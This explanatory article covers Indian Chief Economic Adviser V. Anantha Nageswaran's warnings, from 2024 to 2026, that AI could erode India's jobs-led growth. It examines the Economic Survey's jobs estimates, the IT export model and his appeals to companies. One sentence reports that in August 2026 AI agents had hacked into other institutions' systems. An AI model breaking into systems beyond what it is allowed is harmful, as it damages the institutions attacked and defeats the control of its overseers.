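# V. Anantha Nageswaran's warnings that AI threatens India's jobs-led growth

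## Nageswaran's office and India's need for jobs

V. Anantha Nageswaran, an Indian economist, has been Chief Economic Adviser (CEA) to the Government of India since 28 January 2022, and the government has extended his term to March 2027. In speeches, interviews and official documents in 2024 and 2025, he warned that artificial intelligence could take over work faster than India can create jobs, and he asked Indian companies to consider the effect on jobs when they adopt it. He holds a doctorate in finance from the University of Massachusetts Amherst, worked for Swiss banks from 1994 to 2011, and was a part-time member of the prime minister's economic advisory council before becoming CEA.

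The chief economic adviser heads the finance ministry's economic division, advises the government and prepares the Economic Survey, the annual report on the economy that the ministry presents to Parliament before the budget. The adviser cannot make policy. Arvind Subramanian, who held the post from 2014 to 2018, wrote that it came with no executive responsibility and that the Survey was its only clearly defined task. Nageswaran's warnings about AI are therefore advice from inside the government that ministers are free to reject.

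### Who speaks in the Economic Survey

Much of Nageswaran's writing on AI is in two Economic Surveys, which he wrote with others. When finance minister Nirmala Sitharaman tabled the first in July 2024, an agency report in Business Standard said a team he led had prepared it. The acknowledgments in the Ministry of Finance's *Economic Survey 2023-24* (2024) include thanks to the minister for her comments and the names of scores of officials. Only Nageswaran signed the preface, but he ends it in the plural, on behalf of his division ("we may have made mistakes").

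Six months later he went further. In the preface to the ministry's *Economic Survey 2024-25* (2025), which he signed on 31 January 2025, he wrote, "I am responsible for the views expressed and the errors, if any". The acknowledgments still describe the volume as a collective effort. It is fair to read the prefaces of the two documents as Nageswaran's own opinions and the chapters as the work of economists under his direction, with the minister's observations taken into account. His responsibility for the chapters doesn't mean that he drafted them or that they are government policy.

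### How the ministry arrived at 78.5 lakh jobs a year

The jobs figure behind his warnings comes from the Economic Survey 2023-24's chapter *Employment and Skill Development*, in which the ministry's economists estimated that India needs an average of nearly 78.5 lakh (7.85 million) new jobs a year outside agriculture until 2030. They described their method as a simple model with some assumptions.

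They began by estimating how many people were at work in 2022-23. They took the share of Indians of all ages who work, 54.4 per cent of men and 27.0 per cent of women, from the government's household survey of employment. Multiplying those shares by the health ministry's population projections gave about 565 million workers. The definition is generous, since thirty days of economic activity in a year are enough to count as employed.

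Next they projected the size of the workforce. They held the men's share constant, so the number of working men grows only as fast as the male population. They let the women's share rise by one percentage point a year, to 40 per cent in 2036. Women's participation in the labour force (from age 15 up) had been rising faster than that, from 23.3 to 37.0 per cent in the five years to 2022-23. But rural women going into farming and allied work drove much of that rise, and the new jobs in the model have to come from other sectors.

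Finally, the economists assumed that agriculture's share of the workforce will fall from 45.8 per cent in 2023 to a quarter in 2047, or about 0.87 percentage points a year. They added the people who leave farming to the growth in the workforce, for a total of between 77 and 81 lakh in every year from 2024 to 2036.

These assumptions seem to require more than 78.5 lakh (7.85 million) jobs. The workforce figures imply that India has roughly 670 million women and girls, so raising the share who work by one percentage point a year adds about 6.7 million workers annually. The ministry also assumes that the share of all workers, men and women, outside agriculture rises in the first year from 54.2 to about 55.1 per cent. In 2023, 306.2 million of the 565 million workers were outside agriculture. A year later, with 6.7 million more women at work, the figure would be about 314.8 million of 571.7 million.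 That is an increase of 8.6 million non-farm jobs, before counting population growth. This rough check suggests that the ministry's figure is at the low end of what its own assumptions require. In *How Can India Create More Jobs?*, a paper for the Delhi think tank Centre for Policy Research, Ghani (2026) put the need at 10 to 12 million new jobs a year if India is to be a developed country by 2047.

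The figure of 78.5 lakh measures how many jobs India would need to have more women in paid work and far fewer people on farms. If the jobs don't come, most of these people will stay in farming or at home and won't be counted as unemployed, which is partly why India could report an unemployment rate of only 3.2 per cent in 2022-23. The model also does not account for jobs that AI might remove, so any office workers displaced by machines would need jobs on top of the 78.5 lakh.

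It is harder to say how many non-farm jobs India creates now. Nageswaran complained in the July 2024 preface that the country lacks timely data on formal and informal job creation, which rules out an objective analysis of the labour market. The partial counts he cited are small compared with the need. Factory employment rose from 10.4 million in 2013-14 to 13.6 million in 2021-22, or about 400,000 a year. Employment in small unincorporated businesses outside farming and construction fell slightly, from 111 million in 2015-16 to 109.6 million in 2022-23. He blamed the banks' bad-debt crisis and then the pandemic for this, and declined to conclude that the economy had lost its ability to create work. The ministry offered the government's production subsidies for manufacturers as one way to help close the gap. They aim to create 6 million jobs over five years, an average of 1.2 million a year,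 or about 15 per cent of the requirement.

In his speeches, Nageswaran rounds the number and extends the period. At the Columbia India Summit in New York on 19 April 2025, he called for at least eight million jobs a year, as Business Today reported in *India must create 8 million jobs a year to meet 2047 goal* (2025). Careers360 (2025) quoted him as saying this must go on "at least for the next 10 to 12 years". He repeated the figure to the Confederation of Indian Industry, a business lobby, on 29 May, according to *CEA Nageswaran Urges India Inc to Balance AI Ambitions* (Outlook Business, 2025). By November he was speaking of nearly eight million a year over 10 to 15 years, according to The Hans India's *AI shift poses new risks as India faces massive job crunch*, which omits the qualifier "non-farm". He was still using the figure at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, as Semafor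 reported in *India warns over AI's threat to youth population* (2026).

The rounding does little harm because the original figure is rough, but the longer horizon deserves more caution. The yearly estimates in the ministry's 2024 chapter stop in 2036, about ten to twelve years from 2025, but a fifteen-year horizon runs to 2040.

### The demographic dividend and where Indians work now

Nageswaran estimates that India's demographic dividend will last 10 to 15 years. A demographic dividend is the boost to growth a country can get while a large share of its people are of working age, provided they find work. India is in that phase now, with a median age of 28.8 according to Ghani. The difficulty is finding work for the people of working age. A young population without jobs earns and spends little, and once it has aged the chance is gone, which is why the ministry's economists called the dividend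 "once-in-a-lifetime". Entrepreneur India's *AI Proving Influential in Healthcare, Time to Revisit GST* quotes Nageswaran linking jobs to spending at a summit in Varanasi: "Unless you create jobs, there will be no household consumption growth".

By the ministry's figures, unemployment in the labour force aged 15 to 29 fell from 17.8 per cent to 10 per cent over the five years to 2022-23, but Nageswaran is concerned about the kind of work people have and what comes next. Of the 565 million workers in 2022-23, more than 45 per cent were in agriculture, 28.9 per cent in services, 13.0 per cent in construction and 11.4 per cent in manufacturing. Only about a fifth of all workers had a regular wage or salary. Well over half were self-employed, including the 18.3 per cent of all workers who worked unpaid in a household enterprise.

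Services made up 55 per cent of the economy in 2023-24, according to a summary of the Survey by PRS Legislative Research, a Delhi institute that briefs legislators. Under a third of India's workers therefore produced over half its output. Jobs-led growth would have to draw on this gap in productivity, because it comes from moving large numbers of people into more productive paid work. A farm labourer who gets a job in a factory, a hospital or an office usually produces more and earns more. India needs millions of such jobs every year, and many of them must suit people without a degree.

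### The services-export model

India's best-known success in creating well-paid work is the export of office services. Companies in richer countries need software written and maintained, calls answered, insurance claims handled and products designed. Much of this can be done anywhere with a good internet connection, and Indian graduates do it for lower pay than graduates in those countries. Some foreign companies buy software services from Indian information technology (IT) companies. Others hand over routine office work, such as running a call centre, to business process outsourcing (BPO) firms. Others open their own offices in India, called global capability centres (GCCs), and hire staff there directly for technology, finance or research.

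In *Technology Services Reimagination Ahead* (2026), NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, credits the industry with three decades of rising exports and millions of jobs. *India's tech industry continues to redefine AI-led transformation, efficiency and skilling* (2026), from the trade association Nasscom, estimates the industry's revenue at $315 billion for the financial year to March 2026, including $246 billion from exports. IT services accounted for $149 billion of the total revenue, engineering and research for $63 billion, business process work for $59 billion, and software products and hardware for the rest. In *India Tech's Next Innings*, a Boston Consulting Group report, Gupta, Gandhi and Bahal (2026) put the industry's contribution at nearly 7 per cent of GDP. That figure is close to the industry's revenue divided by GDP, so its share of value added is probably somewhat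 lower.

The industry employs far fewer people than its reputation suggests. Nasscom estimates, as Dataquest reports in *Nasscom outlook*, that it employed 5.95 million people in 2025-26, about one Indian worker in a hundred. After more than thirty years of growth, it employs about as many people as India needs to place in new non-farm jobs every nine months. It added a net 135,000 staff in 2025-26, less than 2 per cent of the 7.85 million new non-farm jobs India needs each year.

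An industry of this size could not meet India's need for jobs even if AI had never appeared. It matters to Nageswaran's case because it brings in a great deal of foreign income and has offered educated young Indians a route into salaried work. It was also already growing with fewer new hires. Revenue rose 6.1 per cent in 2025-26 while headcount rose 2.3 per cent, and Business Standard reported that Nasscom's president, Rajesh Nambiar, agreed that campus recruitment had come down.

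### Main statements of 2024 and 2025

- 22 July 2024: the Economic Survey 2023-24, with passages on AI in his preface and in chapter 8; The Pioneer ran the agency story as *AI casts huge pall of uncertainty over impact on workers* (2024).
- 31 January 2025: the Economic Survey 2024-25, with a separate chapter, "Labour in the AI Era: Crisis or Catalyst?"
- 19 April 2025: speech at the Columbia India Summit in New York.
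- 29 May 2025: speech to the annual summit of the Confederation of Indian Industry.
- November 2025: webinar of the Indian Council for Research on International Economic Relations and the company Prosus, which Lokmat Times covered on 13 November in *Need 8 million jobs annually to reap demographic advantage, AI to supplement* (2025).

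## Why he says AI threatens India's growth

In the July 2024 preface to the Economic Survey from India's Ministry of Finance, Nageswaran compared India's prospects with China's rise between 1980 and 2015. China rose when world trade was expanding, geopolitics was mostly calm and few governments worried much about the climate. He wrote that India has lost all three advantages and also faces AI, which "casts a huge pall of uncertainty" over workers at every skill level. He expected these four problems together to make high growth harder to sustain for years, even decades.

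He was most specific about services exports. Better telecommunications and the internet had made business process outsourcing possible, and he thought the next wave of technology might end it. He cited an Economist article on research predicting that India's services exports would decline slowly over ten years. He also noted that IT hiring had slowed significantly in the previous two years, but didn't say how much of the slowdown he attributed to AI.

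He wrote that deploying AI is "probably one of the last things a growing ...", and described the technology as capital-intensive and energy-intensive. By standard economic reasoning, India should favour production that uses many people and few machines, because it has plenty of workers and little capital. But the objection about capital applies more to data centres than to the software that runs in them, since an Indian company that rents an AI model by the month spends almost no capital of its own. Nageswaran observed in November 2025, according to The Hans India, that price cuts by global AI platforms would speed up adoption. Cheap rental would therefore weaken his objection about capital while increasing the threat to jobs.

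Nageswaran also rejected the idea that, if AI makes a country richer overall, taxing the winners and compensating the losers would be enough. He cited a paper by International Monetary Fund staff that recommended taxes along those lines, but said that a job provides dignity, self-respect and standing in the family and the community as well as income. By that standard, India's transition to AI could fail even if GDP rose.

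Countries have usually developed by moving people from farms into factories and then into services. In the preface, Nageswaran wrote that protectionism, excess industrial capacity and AI are all reducing the growth that factories and services can provide, and he asked, "Can the farm sector be the saviour?" He had in mind better-paid farming, food processing and exports that would attract young people from the cities. This fits awkwardly with the jobs target in the same volume, which assumes that people will steadily leave farming and would include new jobs in food processing but not additional farm workers.

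### From lost jobs to slower growth

In July 2024 Nageswaran said little about how job losses in one industry could slow a whole economy. Six months later, his economists described a mechanism in *Labour in the AI Era* (2025), chapter 13 of the Economic Survey 2024-25.

They began with earlier technological revolutions, which displaced large numbers of workers. Those who adapted earned more, while others' pay fell. The damage was worst in places and occupations where people had underestimated the coming change. In early industrial Britain, wages lagged behind productivity, and displaced workers could take decades to find another livelihood. The economists called this episode "Engle's pause" and described it as a time of lasting unemployment. Historians spell it "Engels' pause" and use the term for a period of stagnant wages.

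India can't risk a repeat, the economists argued, because it has a labour surplus. It already needs nearly eight million new non-farm jobs a year. In a country short of workers, a dismissed clerk can fill another vacancy, but in India the clerk joins others already looking for work.

India's economy also depends heavily on services, and a significant share of its IT workers do low-value work. The economists considered these jobs the most susceptible to automation, because companies can cut costs by replacing the people who do them. Their examples were the call-centre industry in the Philippines and PhonePe, an Indian payments company. According to the Business Standard headline they cited, PhonePe had cut its support staff by 60 per cent while its transactions grew fortyfold. PhonePe is the more worrying case because it cut jobs while its business was growing. Foreign clients can also eliminate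 Indian jobs, as when a bank in New York ends its contract with an Indian supplier and does the work with AI.

India's growth relies on consumption, and the economists argued that when displaced workers lose wages and spend less, the businesses that sell to them suffer too. If the worst projections came true, they wrote, this could disrupt the country's growth.

The argument is weakest when it moves from office jobs to the whole economy. The technology industry employs about one Indian worker in a hundred. If AI removed a third of its jobs, about two million people would lose their work, a quarter of the number of jobs India needs to create every year. That would be painful, but it would not by itself derail an economy of India's size. The damage would have to spread through lost spending by well-paid staff, lost export income, or similar cuts in banks and other offices. The economists did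 not estimate any of these effects.

They relied instead on other people's forecasts and surveys. The International Labour Organization estimated that nearly 75 million jobs worldwide were at complete risk of automation. In a survey by the Indian Institute of Management Ahmedabad, 68 per cent of white-collar workers expected AI to automate their jobs partly or fully within five years. Neither figure shows how many people will lose their wages, because the first counts jobs that AI could do and the second measures what workers expect.

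A few very large companies control AI research and development, and the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz have warned that such technology could produce winner-takes-all results that harm developing countries. If an Indian company replaces its staff with a foreign AI service, part of the money it used to pay in wages leaves the country instead of being spent in Indian shops.

### Preparing for a crisis that may not happen

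The economists admitted that they did not know how large the effects would be or when they would come. They argued that policymakers should still take any outcome with "tremendous consequences" seriously, "no matter how low the probability is", and should prefer being overprepared to having to manage the fallout. They borrowed a distinction from Alan Greenspan, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, between risk, where the probabilities can be estimated, and uncertainty, where they are unknown. An insurer, for example, can estimate the risk of a house fire from past fires.

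The rule makes sense when preparing for a jobs crisis costs less than the damage it would prevent on average. This is true when *p* × *r* × *H* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the probability of a crisis, *H* is the damage it would do, *r* is the share of that damage that preparation would prevent, and *C* is the cost of preparing. If a crisis would cost India 10 per cent of a year's GDP and preparation would prevent half of that loss, then even if the chance of a crisis were only one in twenty, preparing would be worthwhile as long as it cost less than 0.25 per cent of GDP.

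Taken literally, though, "no matter how low" removes *p* from the calculation, and then the rule can justify almost anything. A country that held back AI might lose its export customers to rivals that used it, which is also a grave outcome of unknown probability. The rule is a good argument for measures that are cheap or useful in any case, such as better schooling, but a much weaker one for slowing AI down.

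Nageswaran later reasoned about AI's security risks in the same way his economists had reasoned about jobs. In August 2026, after AI agents had hacked into other institutions' systems, he told a financial-sector audience that people generally ignore risks until they become real. He doubted that the sector would have "the luxury of time", according to The Pioneer's *Build AI safeguards before adoption* (2026).

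### His doubts, and the time he thought India had

Nageswaran has also expressed doubts about his own warning. In the preface he signed for India's Ministry of Finance in January 2025, he called the AI chapter "a brave attempt" to offer some hypotheses, and wrote that it tentatively suggested that "some of the fears might be misplaced". He thought that with the right education, India might minimise or even eliminate the harm to employment.

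Yet he also wrote that while rapidly ageing societies might welcome AI, policymakers in countries with plenty of workers have to question whether they need it at all. If the answer is unclear, they should look harder at the costs and benefits. This is milder than his view in July 2024, when he all but said they did not need it. India can only partly decide this for itself, because its foreign customers will make their own choice.

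The economists' main reason for hope was that AI would spread slowly. They thought that a technology must become practical, reliable, well supplied with infrastructure and economical with resources before a whole economy adopts it, and that AI in January 2025 fell short on all four:

- Practicality: companies had yet to show that chatbots worked well in customer service, because customers preferred to take complex questions to a human.
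- Reliability: an error rate of 10 per cent does little harm when a person is using AI privately and can correct the mistakes, but it is unacceptable in a self-driving car. While humans had to check what AI produced, displacement might stay limited.
- Infrastructure: the industrial revolution needed canals and turnpike roads, and home appliances needed an electricity grid. AI needs data centres, a reliable supply of chips and large amounts of data that people have cleaned.
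- Resources: Google's first "transformer" model, the forerunner of today's chatbots, cost about $930 to train. OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $78.4 million and Google's Gemini Ultra $191.4 million. The world's data centres already used more electricity than Italy.

They added that AI was so new that rich and poor countries were on an equal footing in finding uses for it.

This reasoning works better for a hospital or a railway than for a call centre, which already has computers, a fast connection and recordings of its calls. The economists expected AI to replace people in routine office services. They doubted that chatbots could handle customer service, but they had already cited PhonePe's cuts to its support staff. They also opened the chapter by noting that OpenAI expected office-ready "AI workers" by the end of 2025.

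The economists wanted India to use this time to build three kinds of institutions. Two came from a 2018 speech by Andrew Haldane, then chief economist of the Bank of England, and the third was their own.

Enabling institutions give people the skills to change jobs. They match education to what employers need and help workers move into new occupations before long unemployment makes them hard to employ. For India, the economists wanted these institutions to move people from low-skill services into medium- and high-skill jobs, where they expected AI to assist workers rather than replace them.

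Insuring institutions help people through the change with safety nets, protection of workers' rights, credit, housing and social support. The economists' examples include Britain's National Insurance Act of 1911 and the Beveridge Report of 1942, which laid the basis for the British welfare state. Britain was discouragingly slow to create such protections, passing the 1911 act about a century and a half after the industrial revolution began. Insurance that replaces lost wages also suits salaried office staff best. Well over half of India's workers are self-employed, and a shopkeeper whose customers have lost their jobs would be much harder to cover.

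Stewarding institutions, the economists' own addition, would monitor new technology across all sectors, spot threats and opportunities early, and balance public welfare against innovation. They would also promote transparency and accountability, above all in healthcare, health insurance and education. This is the vaguest of the proposals. The economists denied that stewardship meant restricting innovation or dictating a narrow set of uses. But they wrote that if AI makes economic sense for its users and not for society, policymakers must step in and "take some hard decisions". They did not explain how a stewarding body could do that without restricting innovation or dictating uses.

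### Threatened jobs and safer careers

Nageswaran's speeches gradually became more specific about which jobs were at risk. *Be cautious about AI* (Chitravanshi and Rajora, 2024) reported his address to the All India Management Association on 11 September 2024, in which he said that AI could both augment and displace labour, and that nobody knew what it would do to jobs in services. He concluded that India could not abandon agriculture as a source of employment. He also warned against treating labour as a commodity, which he said had eroded small towns and cities in the developed world.

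In this speech he treated farming as a fallback, a more modest role than the "saviour" he described in his July preface. Farms can take in people who find no other work, as they did during the pandemic. But jobs-led growth depends on people leaving low-productivity farm work, so a country that falls back on farming gives up much of that growth, even though it protects its people from the worst.

Careers360's *India has to generate 8 million jobs per year* (2025) reports that in his Columbia speech of 19 April 2025 he said AI "may have a big role in taking away entry-level jobs", and that low-end IT-enabled services might also come under threat. He pointed out that some of today's rich countries did not have to deal with AI and robotics as they developed. He also argued that the choice of technology belongs to policymakers as well as technologists.

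At a webinar of the Indian Council for Research on International Economic Relations on 4 November 2025, Nageswaran said AI was developing in a way that would replace labour. He said large capital-intensive companies would hire even less than before, which would increase inequality in India. He wanted India to find the vocations for young people that AI would disrupt least, such as elder care, counselling and plumbing, and to make them "respectable and fashionable", according to Rajora (2025), in *India Needs To Find Vocations Least Impacted By AI*.

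Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics, agreed with him at the same event. Acemoglu said that many developing countries compete through their middle-skilled workers, so real advances in AI would close the routes to growth that India and South-East Asia had followed. This claim is stronger than the one in the ministry's chapter, because the loss would include jobs India had not yet created.

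Nageswaran saw good uses for AI. It could bring education to remote parts of the country and help change a school culture of rote learning, Rajora reported. According to The Hans India, he wanted it to support workers in healthcare and education rather than replace them, so that they could offer good services in places that lack them. India has many such places, which makes this his most persuasive example of augmentation. A nurse with an AI assistant might treat patients who now see nobody, without taking another health worker's job.

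The advice about careers is harder to assess. Plumbing and elder care need hands and physical presence, which software lacks. Counselling is a stranger choice because it is largely conversation, which chatbots can already do. Demand is also a problem, because Indian households pay for plumbers and carers, while foreign clients pay for much of India's software work. If AI cuts office workers' salaries, as Nageswaran fears, their households will have less to spend on plumbing and care.

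### What changed in 2026

On 7 February 2026 Nageswaran said that coding and other cognitive jobs were under threat, and that AI would affect future hiring more than it would cause layoffs, NDTV (2026) reported. Reduced hiring can hurt India badly even without mass layoffs, because millions of young people there are looking for their first job. It is also harder to notice, since companies don't announce the graduates they decide not to recruit.

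He also listed four areas from the government's budget that AI would not affect: the care economy, allied health professions, tourist guiding and the "orange economy" of culture, content and creative work. The orange economy is a poor fit for this list because AI systems already write text and make pictures and music.

Later that month, at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, he called for a national commitment to align AI adoption with "mass employability", starting with better teaching of basic skills. "The window is still open, but it is not indefinite," he said, according to Outlook Business' *AI Will Determine India's Future of Growth, Social Stability* (2026). A year earlier his economists had presented slow adoption as a reason to think India had time, but he was now telling his audience to act at once.

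In June he seemed to draw back. He said in an interview, published by The Tribune as *AI can be more disruptive*, that there was "far too much fear and far too little information" about AI, and he blamed hype and investment cycles for much of the talk of job losses. He recalled that people had expected computers and cash machines to destroy jobs, but they had created new kinds of work. In the same interview, though, he said that AI could be more disruptive than earlier technologies because it affects both cognitive and skill-based jobs. These remarks are compatible because he thinks that the potential damage is large and that nobody has good data on it yet, much as he wrote in his preface of January 2025.

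His advice to the young had become blunter. He said in Business Today's *MBA era is over* (2026) that the advantages of a degree in software, computer science or business came largely from globalisation and might not last. Free Press Journal's *CEA Nageswaran Calls For Shift From White-Collar Jobs To Trade Skills* reports that he recommended plumbing, welding and carpentry. This advice is the biggest change in his position. In January 2025 his economists wanted to train people for medium- and high-skill work that AI would make more productive. By mid-2026 he was steering young people away from some of the degrees that lead to that work.

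He gave two speeches in one week that September. On the 15th, he repeated his oldest point, that India must use AI to complement labour rather than displace it, "because we are a large country", according to Free Press Journal's *India At Economic Inflection Point, Needs New Growth Strategy For AI Era*.

On the 18th he added, at a management education conference, that young professionals have traditionally learned their trade by doing routine tasks, which AI now does. He said: "The bottom rungs of the ladder are being sawn off." If the apprenticeship disappears, he asked, where will the next generation's judgement come from? He urged business schools to teach judgement directly and said that "adding one AI elective will not be enough", according to Free Press Journal's *Bottom Rungs Being Sawn Off* (2026).

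Even if AI left every senior position in place, India could run short of people able to fill them in twenty years. A company has little reason to prevent this, because it can save money on trainees now and hope to hire experienced staff from a competitor later. But if every company does this, there will be no experienced staff to hire. Losing on-the-job training is also a problem for the enabling institutions of the 2025 chapter, because classroom teaching is a poor substitute for years of practice.

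In October 2026 Nageswaran warned of five economic and financial risks from AI. The Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026) reported the warning under a headline about who would pay if excessive enthusiasm for AI proved costly. His list includes jobs, human capability, the debt that funds data centres, and the public finances. In 2024 he feared that AI would work well enough to replace people. He now also worries about what happens if it fails to earn back the money that investors have borrowed to build it.

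## What he asks of Indian companies

Nageswaran hopes companies will prevent much of this damage themselves. He has repeatedly asked them to adopt AI in ways that keep people in work, but he has not proposed a law requiring it. In his July 2024 preface, he wrote that businesses owe it to themselves and to society to consider how AI can augment labour. He set no target and didn't say what a company should do if replacing people were cheaper.

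In his speech to the All India Management Association on 11 September 2024, he said government and companies were equally responsible for considering AI's medium-term consequences. Chitravanshi and Rajora reported him as saying that India needs "a greater compact between the private sector, government, and the public" to avoid the social harm of capital-intensive growth.

The public was soon left out of this compact, which is odd for an agreement about people's jobs. In the Economic Survey 2024-25, his economists proposed a "tripartite compact" between government, the private sector and academia. He named the same three groups at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, according to Outlook Business. Universities can train workers, but they have much less reason than a trade union to complain when a company breaks its commitments.

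### Profits, pay and the warning of a tax

In January 2025 Nageswaran told Assocham, a business association, that companies had used their profits to pay down debt and should now invest and hire. Otherwise, he said, too few people would be able to buy their products, and underpaying workers would be "self-destructive", according to Outlook Business' *CEA Nageswaran Sends a Clear Message to India Inc*.

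The Survey at the end of that month also reported that corporate profitability had reached a 15-year peak in 2023-24 while wages lagged. Nageswaran said in Outlook Business' *High Profit Growth, Low Wage Hikes* that higher pay was "not a moral ask", because companies would benefit from the extra demand. NDTV's *Private Sector Must Share Profits With Employees For Growth* reported that he described a "huge disparity" between growth in profits and in staff spending when he presented the Survey to the press. He also told companies to weigh AI's benefits against its social costs, according to Informist's *CEA calls on pvt sector to weigh AI benefits with social costs*.

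A company that replaces staff with software cuts its wage bill and raises its profits, so AI could widen the gap between profits and wages that already worried Nageswaran.

In paragraph 13.66 of its AI chapter, the Survey asked companies to show "a high degree of social responsibility" and to introduce AI gradually and with sensitivity. If they did not, it warned, people would demand that the government intervene and compensate those who had lost out, and these demands would become "irresistible". The state would have to fund this by taxing the profits that companies made by replacing labour. The Survey expected this to leave everyone worse off and reduce India's potential growth.

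They were predicting something they wanted to avoid, and did not recommend the tax, a limit on automation or a quota of human staff. The Government of India has kept to this approach since. In its Economic Survey of January 2026, it favoured binding obligations on AI only where the risks and imbalances are greatest.

The economists said that the International Monetary Fund had suggested the tax, citing a 2024 staff paper by Cazzaniga and colleagues, *Gen-AI: Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work*. But that paper mainly recommends digital infrastructure and skills for poorer countries, and better regulation, help with changing jobs and protection for displaced workers in richer ones. IMF staff discussed taxes more fully in a separate note in June 2024. They advised against special taxes on AI, because these could hold back productivity, and preferred stronger taxes on capital income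 in general.

The prospect of a tax is also unlikely to change what any one company does. If replacing staff saves a company ₹100 and the state later takes ₹30, the company is still ₹70 better off. A tax on profits could deter only projects that were barely worth doing, for instance if the company could not deduct the cost of the software.

Such a tax would also be hard to collect. A start-up that has never employed call-centre staff has not replaced any workers of its own, even if it takes all its customers from a company that employs thousands. And when a foreign client replaces an Indian supplier with AI, the saving appears in the client's accounts abroad, where India can't easily tax it.

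### The speech of 29 May 2025

Nageswaran made his best-known appeal at the Confederation of Indian Industry's annual summit in New Delhi. He accepted that companies would need more AI, and more of the processors that run it, to be competitive and productive. But he said India also had to create eight million jobs a year, so both companies and the government needed policies that favoured labour-intensive manufacturing, according to The Hindu's *CEA Nageswaran cautions private sector about need to strike a balance* (2025). He wanted businesses to discuss this among themselves and with the government, rather than rely on public policy.

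Nageswaran said that using an end-to-end AI system, which does a whole job from start to finish, was a business decision and not inevitable. A company could decide where to stop using AI and employ people instead. An insurer, for example, could have AI read each claim and draft a decision, but keep staff to check the draft and talk to the customer. He based his argument on research by an independent AI analyst in Berkeley, California, whom KNN India's *CEA Nageswaran Cautions Private Sector On AI Deployment Impact On Employment* (2025) did not name.

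Not everyone in the AI industry believes this choice exists. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) called the choice between tools that assist workers and agents that replace them "a false choice". They argued that someone will build agents that fully replace workers, because such agents will be far more useful than tools, and that the only real decision is whether to speed this up or wait for others to do it. They published this on the blog of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion.

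Their argument is mostly about whether anyone will invent such agents, while Nageswaran was talking about whether an Indian company has to use them, so both could be right. An insurer that can buy a fully automated claims system is still free to keep its claims staff, but it may not be able to afford to if its competitors buy the system and cut their prices.

He then returned to profits, which had grown fourfold, from ₹7.2 lakh crore to ₹28.7 lakh crore (₹28.7 trillion) in March 2024, while companies' capital formation, their investment in assets such as factories and equipment, had only tripled. Business Northeast's *CEA asks India Inc to boost investment workers' compensation* (2025) quotes these figures and places the growth in investment in "the second decade", apparently the ten years or so to 2024. Over ten years, profits would have grown by about 15 per cent a year and investment by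 about 12 per cent. He called the gap small, but investment would have ended the period a third higher if it had kept up with profits.

He said that profits had also grown faster than pay and hiring, and that India could "ill afford" this for the next 25 or 30 years. Business Northeast and Deccan Chronicle's *CEA Urges India Inc to Boost Capex, Worker Pay to Sustain Growth* both quote him as saying the opposite, that profit growth "trailed the growth in compensation". He either misspoke or was misquoted, because both newspapers also report that he asked companies to raise pay in line with profits. Neither gives a figure for pay to compare with the fourfold rise in profits, so this part of his case was the least precise.

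He linked pay to investment through household savings. India will need a great deal of capital over the next 25 years, and much of it has to come from household savings, which can grow only if households earn more. When companies invest, they create better-paid jobs, workers save part of their wages, and companies borrow those savings through banks and markets to invest again. A company that uses its profits to replace staff would weaken this cycle, even if it spent heavily on technology.

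He summed up his message to companies as trust, deregulation and reciprocation, meaning that the government would remove rules and companies would respond by investing, hiring and paying more. He blamed companies for some of the excessive regulation, because they had not always reciprocated the government's trust. But deregulation is a weak reward for hiring, because a company that has just dismissed half its staff benefits from the removal of a rule as much as one that has kept them all.

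### Why one company might not hold back

A company that keeps people in jobs AI could do more cheaply pays the whole cost of keeping them, while competitors that use AI can charge less and take its customers. The danger is particularly great in services exports, because a foreign client can move its contract to another supplier or country. Nageswaran acknowledged the pressure from abroad in July 2026, when he warned that India's advantage in global capability centres could erode as competing countries improved (The Pioneer, *Govt has done its part on GCC, industry must build capabilities*, 2026).

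His reply is that companies depend on the wages they pay. He made this argument most fully in a September 2026 speech about wages in general to the All India Management Association. He said that a healthy market needs customers who can afford to buy, and that "those customers are, in the end, someone's workers". Companies can raise profits by holding down pay, but only "until the customers run out of savings", according to Business Standard's *Gains must be fairly shared with workers for sustainable growth* (2026).

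This may be a good reason for companies as a group to want restraint, but it gives a single company very little reason to hold back first. Suppose each of 100 similar companies can save ₹10 crore (₹100 million) a year by replacing staff. Each time one does, the lost wages reduce profits by ₹15 crore in total, spread evenly across all 100. The company that replaces its staff gains ₹10 crore and loses only ₹0.15 crore. It comes out ahead whatever the others do, so all of them do it. Each then saves ₹10 crore but loses ₹15 crore, ending up ₹5 crore worse off.

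The example also depends on the total loss being larger than the saving, which Nageswaran has not shown. Companies might invest what they save or pass it on in lower prices, and either would support demand. If the loss were only ₹5 crore, companies would gain even if they all automated, and workers would bear the cost, so asking companies to pay people properly would be an appeal to their morals rather than to their self-interest.

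His argument is weakest for technology, the industry he worries about most, because India's technology companies earn more than three-quarters of their revenue from exports. If they dismiss programmers in Bengaluru, local shops and landlords lose business, but the companies' customers in New York and London are no poorer. A company that sells soap or motorcycles to Indian households has much more reason to care about Indian wages, though most of its customers work for other employers.

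Nageswaran partly recognises the problem of cost. In the same September speech, he said that the honest way to earn a better return was to reduce real costs, and that governments should help with cheaper power, affordable land and less paperwork. These measures would make Indian companies more competitive without cutting anyone's pay, and companies that grew might hire more people. But they would do little to change the choice between a clerk and software, because a company with a smaller electricity bill can still save money by replacing the clerk.

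Companies can be caught in the same trap when they decide whether to invest. In *Why India Inc Isn’t Investing in the Growth Story*, the economic commentator Kaul (2026) recounted Nageswaran's complaint that the profits of India's 500 leading listed companies had grown by more than 30 per cent a year since the pandemic, while private investment had been disappointing. Kaul connected companies' reluctance to build and expand with weak consumption. If Kaul is right, companies are waiting for customers to spend more, but customers can't do that until companies hire and pay more.

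An appeal can still make a difference where the choice is close. Many companies don't know whether an AI system will save money once they have paid for it, corrected its mistakes and dealt with angry customers. A request from the government's chief economist might persuade their boards to retrain staff and wait a year. It is much less likely to do so when the savings are large and certain, which is when companies would cut the most jobs.

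### How business has responded

The day before the May 2025 speech, N. Chandrasekaran, chairman of the IT company Tata Consultancy Services, wrote in its annual report that autonomous robots and AI agents promised a future of AI-assisted office functions and "dark factories", which run with hardly any people in them. The Hindu mentioned this in its report of the speech, although it came too early to be an answer to Nageswaran. The head of one of India's largest private employers was presenting as a promise something very close to what Nageswaran feared.

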